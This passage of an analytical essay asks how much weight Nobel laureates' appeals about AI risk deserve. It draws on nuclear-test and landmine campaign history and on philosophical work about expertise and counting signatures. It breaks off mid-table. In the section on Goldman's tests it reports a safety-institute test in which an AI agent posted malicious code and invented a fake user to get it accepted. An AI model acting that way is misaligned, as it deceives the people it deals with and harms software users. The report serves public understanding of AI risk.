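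The disarmament organisations are blunter. Ruth Mitchell, who chairs the board of the physicians' group IPPNW, said the integration of AI with nuclear weapons systems was "already well underway". She concluded in the Peace and Health Blog that, since nobody can reverse it, "we must eliminate nuclear weapons". Karen Hallberg, an Argentine physicist, is secretary general of Pugwash, which brings scientists together to reduce the danger of war. She told Dumont (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*, "I am not afraid; I am concerned", and asked governments to act before the technology outpaces them.

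Behind these statements are four arguments, which are separate enough that a reader could reject one and keep the others.

### Independence from AI companies

1. Many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for the companies that build it, own shares in them, or need their money and computers for research.
2. Audiences have good reason to discount what people say about a product they profit from.
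3. Most laureates owe the AI companies nothing, and many peace laureates have shown that they will speak out at a cost to themselves.
4. Therefore, audiences have a reason to trust a laureate's warning that they lack for most expert testimony.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how what he said would affect the company. If someone that eminent felt constrained, junior researchers probably do too.

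Some laureates work for AI companies. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, and John Jumper won his prize for work done there. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who hold university posts, are independent experts without a Nobel Prize. Employees who warn the public about their employer's product are speaking against their own interest, and many listeners will find that at least as persuasive as having no interest at all.

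Being independent of AI companies also doesn't make someone neutral. IPPNW has campaigned against nuclear weapons since 1980, and Mitchell treats AI as another reason for a conclusion her organisation reached decades ago. The laureates in Rome worked alongside people from the industry, and Aleteia counts 20 AI leaders among the participants. Those leaders may have softened the text or made it better informed. The unusually specific condition on automated self-improvement suggests that they made it at least somewhat better informed.

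### The moral question

1. Researchers can estimate how likely an AI system is to cause a given harm.
2. Whether to accept that risk also depends on how much the benefits matter, who receives them and who would suffer the harm.
3. Technical training gives nobody special authority over those judgements.
4. Therefore, AI experts have no monopoly on the decision, and people with other kinds of standing may take part in it.

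Before the December 2026 summit, Joseph Gerson, co-president of the International Peace Bureau, cited experts who see "up to a 20 percent risk that AI could destroy humanity", according to the Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates*. Gerson has to rely on experts for that number, and they disagree about it. But suppose they all agreed that the risk was 1%, and a company argued that cures for cancer would justify it. An engineer would be no better qualified than a nurse to say whether eight billion people should bear that risk when hardly anyone has asked them.

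The laureates in Chicago also separated facts from values. They accepted that fear of nuclear war had helped keep some stability among nations, but called permanent dependence on fear "a reckless gamble", as the University of Chicago reported. A military strategist could accept the same facts and still think the risk worth taking.

Agnès Callamard, the secretary general of Amnesty International, applied the argument to weapons. In Inter Press Service's *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* (2026), she says the danger is that people choose to delegate moral judgement to software, not that software will suddenly become conscious. "It is we who programme these systems," she says. The agency produced the article with Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation that had an official on the assembly's programme, so the account is not detached. Her objection applies even if an autonomous weapon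 makes fewer mistakes than a soldier, because she thinks a machine should not make that moral judgement at all.

Precaution is a moral choice as well. The peace laureates' December declaration says that developers must prove a technology safe before anyone uses it. Masi (2026) quotes it at length in *L'AI non regolamentata è una minaccia per l'umanità*, an article for the Italian news site Formiche.net. Engineers have no special authority over who should bear the burden of proof, but they do have relevant knowledge about what would count as proof and how long it would take. A long delay would also harm people, such as patients whose treatment arrives ten years later than it could have. The laureates are entitled to weigh that harm against the risk, but they need the facts to do it well.

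The argument so far gives everyone standing to speak, so laureates need a further reason to be heard before others. Pope Leo XIV (2026) offered one in *Partecipanti al Summit dei Premi Nobel per la Pace (2 dicembre 2026)*. He told the peace laureates that their experiences bear witness that people can still reconcile even amid violence and despair, and asked them to extend that commitment to AI. On this view, a laureate is a moral witness, someone who has seen what people do with power and has behaved well under pressure.

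Denis Mukwege has spent decades treating women raped by armed men during the wars in eastern Congo. He probably knows better than most computer scientists how armed groups behave when nobody holds them to account. That experience is relevant to whether anyone should sell them autonomous weapons, but much less so to how soon AI could automate its own research.

A witness can also lose this standing, while a laureate keeps the prize for life. Aung San Suu Kyi won the 1991 Peace Prize for her non-violent struggle for democracy in Myanmar. In 2019 she went to the International Court of Justice to defend the country against an accusation of genocide. Her prize reflects only the committee's judgment of her conduct as of 1991.

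### Bringing rivals together

1. Any effective agreement on AI needs the consent of states, companies and other groups that distrust one another.
2. Officials find it hard to explore concessions in public, and may refuse an invitation from a rival.
3. Laureates have standing with several sides and no power to commit anyone.
4. Therefore, they can host conversations that governments and companies would struggle to arrange for themselves.

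International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) is evidence for this. American and Soviet doctors founded it in 1980, when relations between their governments were dismal. One of them, Evgeni Chazov, was a cardiologist who treated Soviet leaders, so what he heard from American colleagues could reach them. But the doctors did this five years before they won the Nobel Prize, relying on their standing as doctors.

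The Chicago meeting depended more directly on laureates. Schmidt and David Gross, a fellow physics laureate, initiated it after signing a declaration on nuclear weapons in 2024, according to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). The panel discussions were off the record, which lets participants suggest ideas without their governments having to disown them.

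The group in Rome was broader. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* lists both AI industry representatives and "AI workers concerned with the current development of AI", along with religious leaders and nuclear policy experts. Few other hosts could have attracted all of them, though it is hard to know how many came because of the laureates and how many because of the Pope.

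States are harder to bring together than professions. One working group in Rome discussed the prospects for talks between the United States, Russia and China, which it could do without the three governments taking part. James Muller, another of IPPNW's founders, called in the Peace and Health Blog for renewed dialogue between Washington and Moscow, which together have about 90% of the world's nuclear weapons and no arms control treaty between them. Romano Prodi, the former Italian prime minister, told the assembly that rivalry between the United States and China makes real international regulation of AI considerably harder, Inter Press Service reported.

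People who attend a conference about the dangers of AI and nuclear war are likely to be worried about them already. A minister who thinks his country must win the AI race has less reason to go.

### A warning that everyone has heard

1. A government will hold back on AI only if it expects its rivals to hold back too.
2. It can't expect that if it thinks the rivals are unaware of the danger, or that they think it is unaware.
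3. A prominent public warning reaches every government at once, and each can see that the others have heard it.
4. Therefore, the warning can make mutual restraint more likely even if it tells no government anything new.

Game theorists call something common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Michael Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001) uses the idea to explain why societies hold public ceremonies when they could send each person the same message in private. Someone who receives a private message learns what it says, but not who else has read it.

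The effect of a public warning depends on the rewards for racing. Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. If both restrain, each gets 4 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A state that thinks its rival will restrain with probability *p* can expect 4*p* points from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from racing. Restraint is the better choice when *p* is above two-thirds. A state that puts the chance at 60% will race. If a public warning persuades it that its rival is worried too, and this raises its estimate to 70%, it will restrain.

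Now suppose that a state racing alone gets 5 points instead of 3. Racing then brings 3*p* + 2, which is always more than 4*p*. Each state will race even if it is sure the other would hold back, so no announcement will help. The states would need an agreement with inspections and penalties to make racing less attractive.

Much of the disagreement about public warnings is about what would happen to the great power that won a race to build very advanced AI. People who think nobody could control such a system believe the winner would suffer along with everyone else. Some leaders instead expect the winner to gain a decisive military and economic advantage. A laureate may be able to persuade those leaders of the danger, but being heard by all of them at once adds little.

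Hallberg has made a related point about nuclear weapons. The public, scientists and political leaders "have remained mostly silent", she wrote in a Nature article that Pugwash reproduces in *Scientists must step up to avert a nuclear breakout*. Yet 69% of Americans in a YouGov survey cited by Truthout thought that nuclear weapons made the world more dangerous, so the silence doesn't mean that people feel safe. If worried people hear nobody else voice concern, they may well conclude that their view is unusual, and politicians may conclude the same.

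A joint warning can correct that mistake among the public. It is less useful between governments, because each will know the others heard the warning but not whether they believed it.

### The campaign against nuclear tests, 1955 to 1963

The Chicago and Rome participants both ended by quoting "remember your humanity, and forget the rest" from the 1955 Russell-Einstein Manifesto, the precedent that advocates of laureates' appeals most often cite.

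In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. Fallout covered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, a literature laureate, then wrote a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war and looked for scientists on both sides of the Cold War to sign it. The signatories included Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French communist, and Leopold Infeld, who worked in Poland. Albert Einstein signed a week before he died. When Russell presented the manifesto in London on 9 July 1955, it had eleven signatories. Nine were Nobel laureates, and a tenth, Joseph Rotblat, won the Peace Prize forty years later.

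The signatories asked governments to realise, "and to acknowledge publicly", that a world war could not serve their purposes. They evidently thought it mattered for governments to say so in front of one another, a view close to the argument from common knowledge. They also asked scientists to hold a conference.

Six days later, laureates at their annual gathering at Lindau, in southern Germany, issued the Mainau Declaration, warning that nations must renounce force even as a last resort or cease to exist. Otto Hahn, who had won the chemistry prize for discovering nuclear fission, and the physicist Max Born had drafted the declaration. Eighteen laureates signed at first and 52 within a year, but no government renounced force.

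The appeals that followed asked only for an end to nuclear tests. Albert Schweitzer, a doctor and theologian who held the 1952 Peace Prize, made the case in April 1957 in a message that Radio Oslo broadcast. Stations in about fifty countries carried it. Schweitzer is probably the closest precedent for Ressa or Williams, since the other famous signatories were mostly physicists and chemists who understood the bomb better than he did.

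The chemist Linus Pauling won his first Nobel Prize in 1954. In January 1958 he and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, gave the United Nations a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear testing, signed by 9,235 scientists. More than 11,000 eventually signed.

The conference that Russell and Einstein wanted took place in July 1957, when 22 participants from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for this first meeting, and the Pugwash meetings have continued ever since. Participants attended as individuals and mostly talked in private, though some advised their governments.

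On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Historians give the scientists some of the credit. Lawrence Wittner argues in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) that public pressure from the worldwide movement against the bomb, in which Pauling and Schweitzer were prominent, pushed reluctant governments first into a pause in testing and then into a treaty. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), emphasises private contact, and traces how Soviet scientists took ideas from their meetings with Americans back to the Kremlin.

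The best-known of those ideas was the "black box", a sealed, automatic seismic station that could detect underground explosions without foreign inspectors. American and Soviet scientists proposed it at a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, and Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept three such stations that December. Pugwash had helped narrow the disagreement, but the two governments still could not agree on how many inspections should supplement the stations. They therefore left underground tests out of the treaty they signed, which made black boxes unnecessary.

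Other factors also favored a test ban. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside its territory. Researchers had found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in children's teeth, and parents could see the danger without hearing from a laureate. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor with no Nobel Prize, carried messages between the two leaders and the Vatican, and later helped Kennedy campaign for the Senate's approval of the treaty.

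When Gunnar Jahn, chair of the Norwegian Nobel Committee, presented Pauling with the Peace Prize in 1963, he said nobody would suggest that the test ban treaty was Pauling's work. But he asked whether it would have come when it did if no responsible scientist had spent years warning people about the tests. It probably would have come later. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which had worried the public most. It did little to slow the arms race, since the powers moved their tests underground, and most of the nuclear tests in history took place after 1963.

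This precedent supports modest demands more than ambitious ones. An appeal for an end to war by eleven of the most famous scientists and thinkers alive failed. Thousands of less famous ones asked for an end to a visible form of pollution and got most of what they wanted after five years, though events helped them considerably.

### Landmines and nuclear abolition

Two more recent campaigns produced treaties and also won the Peace Prize.

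| | Landmines | Nuclear abolition |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | International Campaign to Ban Landmines, coordinated by Jody Williams | International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) |
| Start | 1992 | 2007 |
| Adoption of the treaty text | 18 September 1997 | 7 July 2017 |
| Announcement of the prize | 10 October 1997 | 6 October 2017 |
| Entry into force | 1 March 1999 | 22 January 2021 |
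| Main absentees | United States, Russia, China | All nuclear-armed states |

The landmine campaign was started by six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and groups that cleared mines or fitted artificial limbs. They documented injuries to civilians, often years after a war had ended, and recruited friendly governments. When the usual disarmament talks stalled, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited any willing state to write a complete ban within about a year. Members of the resulting treaty have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

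ICAN copied much of this approach. It too described the weapon's effects on human bodies and worked with willing states outside the usual forum, and 122 countries voted for its treaty. But landmines are cheap and most armies can do without them, whereas nuclear-armed states believe their survival depends on the bomb, and none of them has joined. The treaty has not yet removed any warheads, but ICAN's supporters hope it will gradually make nuclear weapons less acceptable, as earlier treaties did for chemical and biological weapons.

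The committee announced the landmine prize about three weeks after states had agreed on the treaty text, and the nuclear weapons prize about three months after, so neither prize can have caused the text. Pauling's case is similar, since the committee announced his Peace Prize on the day the test ban entered into force. The committee seems to reward campaigns that have just succeeded. A list of campaigns by peace laureates therefore makes campaigning look more effective than it is, because it leaves out the campaigns that asked for a treaty and got neither the treaty nor the prize.

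A prize could still help afterwards by persuading more states to join. On the day the landmine prize was announced, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, said that his country would sign the treaty, but it never has. Support can also fall when states feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty.

The better evidence for laureates' influence comes from campaigns they started after winning the prize. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) is a partial example, because it grew out of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which won the Peace Prize in 1985. The physicians' standing probably helped ICAN find money and allies, although the treaty banning nuclear weapons still took ten years.

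The Chicago declaration on preventing nuclear war is a less encouraging case. Thirteen laureates issued it in July 2025, and 129 had signed by that autumn, 39 of them in physics, according to Physics Today's *Nobel laureates issue declaration for the prevention of nuclear war* (2025). Far more laureates signed it than have signed any appeal on AI. The signatories asked the United States and Russia to begin talks immediately on a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, but the treaty expired in February 2026 without one. A few months is not long enough to judge a campaign, but the two governments did not grant this specific request from an exceptionally distinguished group.

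### Whether AI is like the bomb

A sceptic could accept this history and still say it has little to do with AI. Governments built and tested the bomb, whereas private companies lead the development of AI, which has many civilian uses. And there has been no AI equivalent of Hiroshima to convince people that the danger is real.

The advocates answer the point about companies by asking states to control them. In the December text quoted by Masi, the peace laureates proposed a treaty under the UN, with an international agency that could verify and enforce the rules. The Rome participants also made demands of developers directly. The landmine campaign offers some encouragement, since private firms made mines too. In 1997 Human Rights Watch named 47 American companies that had supplied mines or their parts, and 17 of them agreed to stop. But mine components were a negligible part of most of those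 companies' sales, whereas a frontier AI developer that stopped building frontier AI would give up its main business.

Replying to Dumont on civilian uses, Hallberg said that nuclear fission had the "same ambivalence". It has produced electricity and medical treatments as well as bombs, and governments still regulated it. Since 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty has let states run reactors on condition that inspectors check where the nuclear material goes. The comparison is useful only up to a point, because enriched uranium is scarce and inspectors can weigh it, while anyone with enough hardware can copy an AI model. The same model can also help a student with chemistry or an attacker with malware.

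If the advocates' demands on frontier AI in general led to a slowdown, it would delay the useful applications that most participants in Rome wanted, along with the dangerous ones. Their demands on AI in nuclear command systems largely avoid this problem because those systems have no civilian use.

AI has had no Hiroshima, and this difference is the hardest to answer. The Rome participants reply, in the preamble published by the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, that the world had a chance to avoid living in fear when nuclear weapons "were first being developed" and failed to take it. They want governments to act at the equivalent moment for AI. Ressa answers instead that the bomb has already gone off. But the damage she describes is gradual and people dispute its causes, so it is unlikely to focus attention as a destroyed city did.

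Two laureates tried to use the chance that the Rome participants describe. Niels Bohr, who won the 1922 physics prize, met Churchill and Roosevelt separately in 1944 and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was ready, hoping to prevent an arms race. Both rejected the idea and agreed to make sure Bohr leaked nothing. In June 1945, two months before the United States dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, a committee of scientists led by James Franck, another physics laureate, advised the American government against a surprise attack and predicted that one would lead to an arms race.

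Laureates' warnings about the bomb failed before Hiroshima and had some success only afterwards, as a sceptic can fairly point out. Advocates can reasonably reply that Bohr and Franck had to work in secret, so they could not rally the public or let each government see that the others had heard the warnings. Laureates who worry about AI can do both. States have also banned at least one weapon before a disaster, when they prohibited lasers designed to blind soldiers in 1995, though no great power had much to lose from the ban.

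The peace laureates' December declaration calls the threat from unregulated AI "qualitatively different" from that of any earlier technology. The laureates mean this as a reason for urgency, and the claim may be true. But the more AI differs from the bomb, the less the advocates can infer from the test ban about whether an appeal will work.

A related difficulty is that such campaigns take years. The test ban came eight years after the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, and ICAN took ten years to get a treaty that no nuclear-armed state has joined. The landmine campaign was the fastest, taking five years from its start to an agreed text. Many signatories of the 2026 appeals think AI companies may automate their own research in less than five years.

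## The case for trusting only relevant expertise

A Nobel Peace Prize is no evidence that its holder can answer factual questions about AI, such as whether AI companies will automate their own research within five years or whether people could control the resulting systems. People who object to laureates' appeals on these grounds can draw on two philosophers, neither of whom was writing about AI.

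### Epistemic trespassing

Nathan Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, criticises experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack competence. An expert, in his sense, has enough evidence to answer a field's questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. A trespasser lacks one or both. He objects to confident opinions, and sees nothing wrong with a physicist who explores a question in biology with an open mind.

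He thinks trespassing is common because so many questions are "hybridized", meaning they need evidence or skills from more than one field. One of his examples is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. Whether AI will escape human control is another such question. The answer depends on how capable AI systems are likely to become and whether training gives them the aims their developers intended. It also depends on whether anyone could contain a system that copied itself to other computers, and whether a company under competitive pressure would switch off a profitable product. Machine-learning researchers, security specialists and economists each know part of this.

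Ballantyne's argument, applied to an expert who faces a question like this, is roughly:

1. The answer depends partly on evidence or skills from another field.
2. The expert does not have them.
3. Forming a judgement without them is not a reliable way to reach the truth.
4. Therefore, the expert should be less confident, unless there is good reason to think the missing evidence or skills would make no difference.

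Ballantyne considers three such reasons. The other field might have nothing relevant to offer, as with astrology. The expert's own evidence might settle the question by itself, though it would then be odd that people still disagree. Or the expert's skills might carry over to the other field, which Ballantyne expects to be among the most common defences.

Psychologists have found that skills carry over fairly well between similar tasks. In one experiment, boys shot at an underwater target with a BB gun. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, the boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit the target. Skills carry over much less reliably to unfamiliar problems. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number.

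Juan Manuel Santos may reasonably think that his experience negotiating with guerrillas would help with an AI treaty, since both involve getting enemies who distrust each other to keep their promises. It would help him much less in judging whether an AI system is hiding its aims. If he got that wrong, he might not notice, because people who know little about a subject often lack the knowledge to see their mistakes.

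### Goldman's five tests

Ballantyne's advice is mainly for experts, while Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between apparent experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence. The table applies them to a peace laureate, an economics laureate and Geoffrey Hinton on whether AI will escape human control.

| Test | Maria Ressa | Daron Acemoglu | Geoffrey Hinton |
|---|---|---|---|
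| Arguments | Detailed on platforms and public information, not on controlling AI systems | Detailed on jobs and productivity, not on controlling AI systems | Detailed, public and directly on the question |
| Agreement from other experts | Some AI researchers agree with the texts she signs, but she relies on them for the technical claims | Much the same | Yoshua Bengio agrees; other leading researchers do not |
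| Credentials | A prize for defending free expression | A prize for research on institutions and prosperity | A physics prize and a Turing Award for work on neural networks |
| Interests | No AI employer, though her news site competes with platforms for readers | A reputation for expecting modest effects from AI | Left Google in 2023, but is now famous for his warnings |
| Track record | Early warnings about social media; none on controlling AI | A ten-year forecast that nobody can check until 2034 | Right about neural networks, wrong about radiologists |

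Hinton does best overall, but each test has limits even for him. Novices usually can't check an expert's premises, so Goldman suggests they look at whether only one side has answers to the other's objections.

Hinton's argument is at least easy to follow. Field (2026) reports in *‘Sock puppets’* that, in Toronto in November 2026, he compared a person supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. At the same event, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code and created a fake user to persuade the software's maintainer to accept it. This is good evidence that current systems sometimes deceive people who get in their way, but a novice can't easily tell how much further a system would have to go before nobody could stop it.

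Experts disagree about whether AI threatens humanity. In 2024, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, dismissed the idea. Credentials don't resolve the disagreement, because the Nobel physics committee judged Hinton's discoveries about neural networks, not his forecasts of their effects on people.

On interests, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, and those with drug company sponsors only 5%. By the same reasoning, novices should discount reassurance from people who sell AI. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Hinton answered Jensen Huang's attack on his predictions. Huang co-founded the chipmaker Nvidia and made his fortune selling the hardware that AI runs on. But anyone can look up what Hinton predicted,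 so Huang's interest is a poor reason to ignore Hinton's record.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse in 2130, but anyone in the right place that day can see whether the prediction was correct. Hinton kept working on neural networks for decades when most AI researchers thought they were a dead end, and he was right. But in 2016 he wrongly predicted that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, and said hospitals should stop training them. He also told the Toronto audience that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed. He has expected AI advances both too early and too late, which is a reason to be unsure of his dates but not to think that he always exaggerates.

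Nobody has a track record on whether AI will escape human control. If it happened, everyone would learn who had been right, but probably too late to use the information. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions more broadly whether Goldman's approach can reliably take novices from uncertainty to a better-justified judgement.

### "Nobel disease"

Ballantyne's leading example of a trespasser is Linus Pauling, who helped win public support for a ban on nuclear tests. Pauling later promoted huge doses of vitamin C for colds, cancer and schizophrenia. He and a colleague reported that 100 cancer patients who took the vitamin lived three to four times as long as 1,000 patients who did not, but they had not matched the two groups by age or stage of disease. Three double-blind trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit, but Pauling dismissed them. Anyone who trusted him on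 vitamins because he had been right about fallout would have been misled.

Lilienfeld, Basterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Nobelists Gone Wild*, describe Pauling and six other science laureates who held what they call weird ideas:

- **William Shockley**, a co-inventor of the transistor, claimed that Black people were genetically less intelligent and proposed paying people he considered genetically disadvantaged to undergo sterilisation.
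- **Brian Josephson**, a physicist, defended telepathy, cold fusion and the idea that water has a memory.
- **Nikolaas Tinbergen**, who studied animal behaviour, thought parents could cure autism by holding their children for long periods.
- **Kary Mullis**, who invented the standard method for copying DNA, denied that HIV causes AIDS.
- **Louis Ignarro**, a pharmacologist, promoted a dietary supplement and by 2012 had received at least $15 million from the company that sold it.
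- **Luc Montagnier**, a co-discoverer of HIV, claimed that vaccines cause autism.

People use the term "Nobel disease" for some laureates' tendency to make unsound claims outside their field. One list of examples names more than 14 laureates, including Ivar Giaever, a physicist who called global warming a "non-problem" at a meeting of laureates in 2015.

In *Nobelprissjukan* (2020), published in the Swedish sceptics' magazine Folkvett, Sven Ove Hansson estimated how common the disease is. He divided the sixteen cases named in an earlier article by the same psychologists by the slightly more than 600 people who had won a science prize, and got 2.7%. He did not think this was especially high, given how common such ideas are in society. With all 21 names from the later list, the figure would be about 3.5%.

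Neither number is a real rate, because the psychologists looked for striking examples and did not check the beliefs of every other laureate. They may have missed many. They also had no comparison group, and other scientists may hold equally strange beliefs that go unrecorded because journalists don't ask. To find out whether laureates are more prone to odd beliefs, a researcher would have to pick some at random, match them with equally distinguished scientists who never won, and count odd beliefs in both groups without knowing who had the prize. Lilienfeld and colleagues say themselves that it is unknown whether laureates are more susceptible. The prize also did not cause every case, since Josephson took up transcendental meditation in the late 1960s, several years before he won.

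The examples prove that someone can be brilliant in one field and hopeless in another, which is enough for Ballantyne's argument. They are a much weaker objection to the appeals on AI. Pauling and Mullis rejected what nearly every specialist believed, whereas laureates who warn about losing control of AI agree with Bengio and many employees of AI companies. The list also covers only science laureates, so it provides no evidence about people like Ressa and Santos.

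### Hinton, Hassabis and Acemoglu in 2026

Even laureates with relevant knowledge reach different conclusions about AI.

Hinton is the most alarmed. In September 2026 he joined Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). In October he joined 400 scientists who want a global body to contain AI, and in mid-November, while European leaders were debating regulation, he warned that humanity could be "toast" if nobody can control the technology (Burne, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*). Asked that month whether AI might exterminate mankind, he said there was "a significant chance of that". He also thinks people could still do a lot to prevent it, and wants development to slow down (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns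 an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

Demis Hassabis agrees that the technology is enormously powerful. In April 2026 he said the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can, would be like "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed". He thought it could come within five years. Hassabis takes the danger seriously and signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but he runs one of the companies racing to build the technology. He did not sign the economists' statement, "We Must Act Now", according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*. Hinton and Hassabis probably disagree more about whether a careful developer should keep going than about what AI will be able to do.

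Acemoglu has long expected much less from AI. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that it would raise productivity across the American economy by less than 1% over ten years. That year he also argued that people who misuse AI deserve more attention than machines with aims of their own. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by July 2026 recent advances had made him more worried about disruption in the near term. That month he signed the statement "We Must Act Now", which does not mention AI escaping human control, and said he wanted to "redirect AI" so that it benefits workers and society.

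A listener who trusts only laureates with relevant knowledge would still have to choose among them, because they disagree. Hinton knows more than Acemoglu about how neural networks learn, and Acemoglu knows more about why new technologies often take decades to change an economy. Of the three, Hassabis knows the most about what unreleased systems can do, but he also has the largest commercial interest.

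### How much sixteen signatures are worth

Sixteen laureates signed "We Must Act Now". Goldman shows why it can be a serious mistake to treat them as sixteen separate pieces of evidence.

Suppose a listener thinks that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that each signature makes it 1.5 times likelier relative to its denial. If the signatories reached their views independently, the listener should multiply by 1.5 sixteen times:

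1 × 1.5¹⁶ ≈ 657

The odds are now about 657 to 1 in favour, and the probability is 99.8%. But suppose that all sixteen relied on the same two sources, such as one set of tests of AI systems and one survey of AI researchers. Then there are only two independent pieces of evidence:

1 × 1.5² = 2.25

The odds are 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 69%. These numbers are only illustrative, since no one knows how strong a laureate's signature is as evidence.

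Goldman's example is a guru with devoted followers. If the followers believe whatever the guru believes, even a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own belief. Followers who agree with the guru only 40% of the time still add nothing if they are just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Another person's agreement counts as evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. An economist's signature therefore adds evidence if the economist checked the tests of AI systems and would have refused to sign had the tests looked unconvincing, but not if the economist signed because a respected colleague asked.

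The sixteen economics laureates probably fall in between. They have studied different parts of the economy, so they may have fairly independent views about how very powerful AI would affect wages. Their views on whether such AI is coming are much less independent, because most of them have to rely on the same AI researchers and the same few measurements.

A list of signatories also leaves out the people who refused to sign. If the organisers had asked 28 laureates and twelve had refused because they disagreed, a listener who counted each refusal as strongly against the claim as each signature for it would be left with the equivalent of four signatures, or odds of about 5 to 1.

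A signature on a warning about AI is more informative when the signer's decision depends more on the strength of the evidence. Someone who has warned about AI for years might sign a new warning with a probability of 90% if the evidence for it were strong and 80% if it were weak. Their signature barely changes the odds that the evidence is strong, because they were likely to sign either way. A sceptic might sign with a probability of 50% if the evidence were strong and 10% if it were weak, so the sceptic's signature multiplies those odds by five. These figures are invented, but they show why an audience may learn more from Acemoglu's signature than from that of a long-standing believer.

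His signature probably doesn't justify a factor of five, however. The statement includes a request to steer AI towards complementing human workers, which Acemoglu wanted long before 2026. Its forecasts use "may" and "could", so he could sign without giving up his own estimate. His remark that recent advances have worried him is better evidence that he has changed his mind than the signature is.

### What people mean by signing

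The calculation assumes that people who sign a text believe it. In *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), tested this on early signatories of the March 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses, and nearly all the early ones from MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. Respondents included professors, active researchers and chief executives on five continents.

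Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. Of two computer scientists who signed, Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

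They signed anyway because they all thought AI development was moving too fast. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious without looking weak to their competitors. Others hoped to get regulators to act or the public to pay attention. Their worries included disinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, job losses and human extinction. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, said that people sign a document like this if they agree with it on average.

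The sample is small, and the people who agreed to talk may differ from those who didn't reply. Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a course, and they didn't interview anyone who had refused to sign. Even so, a few experts who reject most of a text they signed are enough to show that signing doesn't mean endorsing every sentence. Laureates may read more carefully, or they may read less because they are busier.

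A long list of signatories is better evidence for a vague claim, such as that AI needs more attention, than for any particular prediction in the statement they signed. Organisers who keep a statement vague to attract famous names also make each signature less informative.

### The reply

Defenders of the laureates can accept nearly all of this and still object that requiring complete expertise would silence everyone, including Hinton when he discusses treaties. AI policy involves computer science, economics, law, military strategy and ethics, and nobody is an expert in all of them. The economist Noah Smith asks a related question in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*: who gets to define the boundaries of expertise? This is a difficulty for AI because a narrow definition could count mostly company employees as experts.

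Ballantyne suspects that people must trespass into other fields to answer most important questions, and suggests that they do so alongside experts from those fields. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, go further and argue that trespassing is justified more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they add that trespassers must know whom to defer to and take those people's opinions very seriously.

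The Rome assembly partly meets this standard, because laureates worked with AI researchers there, though probably mostly with ones who were already worried. Ballantyne notes that a collaborator should give a representative picture of the other field's evidence, and that outsiders may struggle to tell whether one does. A peace laureate who spoke only to Hinton and Bengio would form a different view from one who also spoke to LeCun.

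The other part of the reply is that a moral demand needs no technical authority. This is true, but appeals usually mix moral demands with predictions, and the reply protects only some of the sentences:

| Claim or demand | Appeal | Does the reply protect it? |
|---|---|---|
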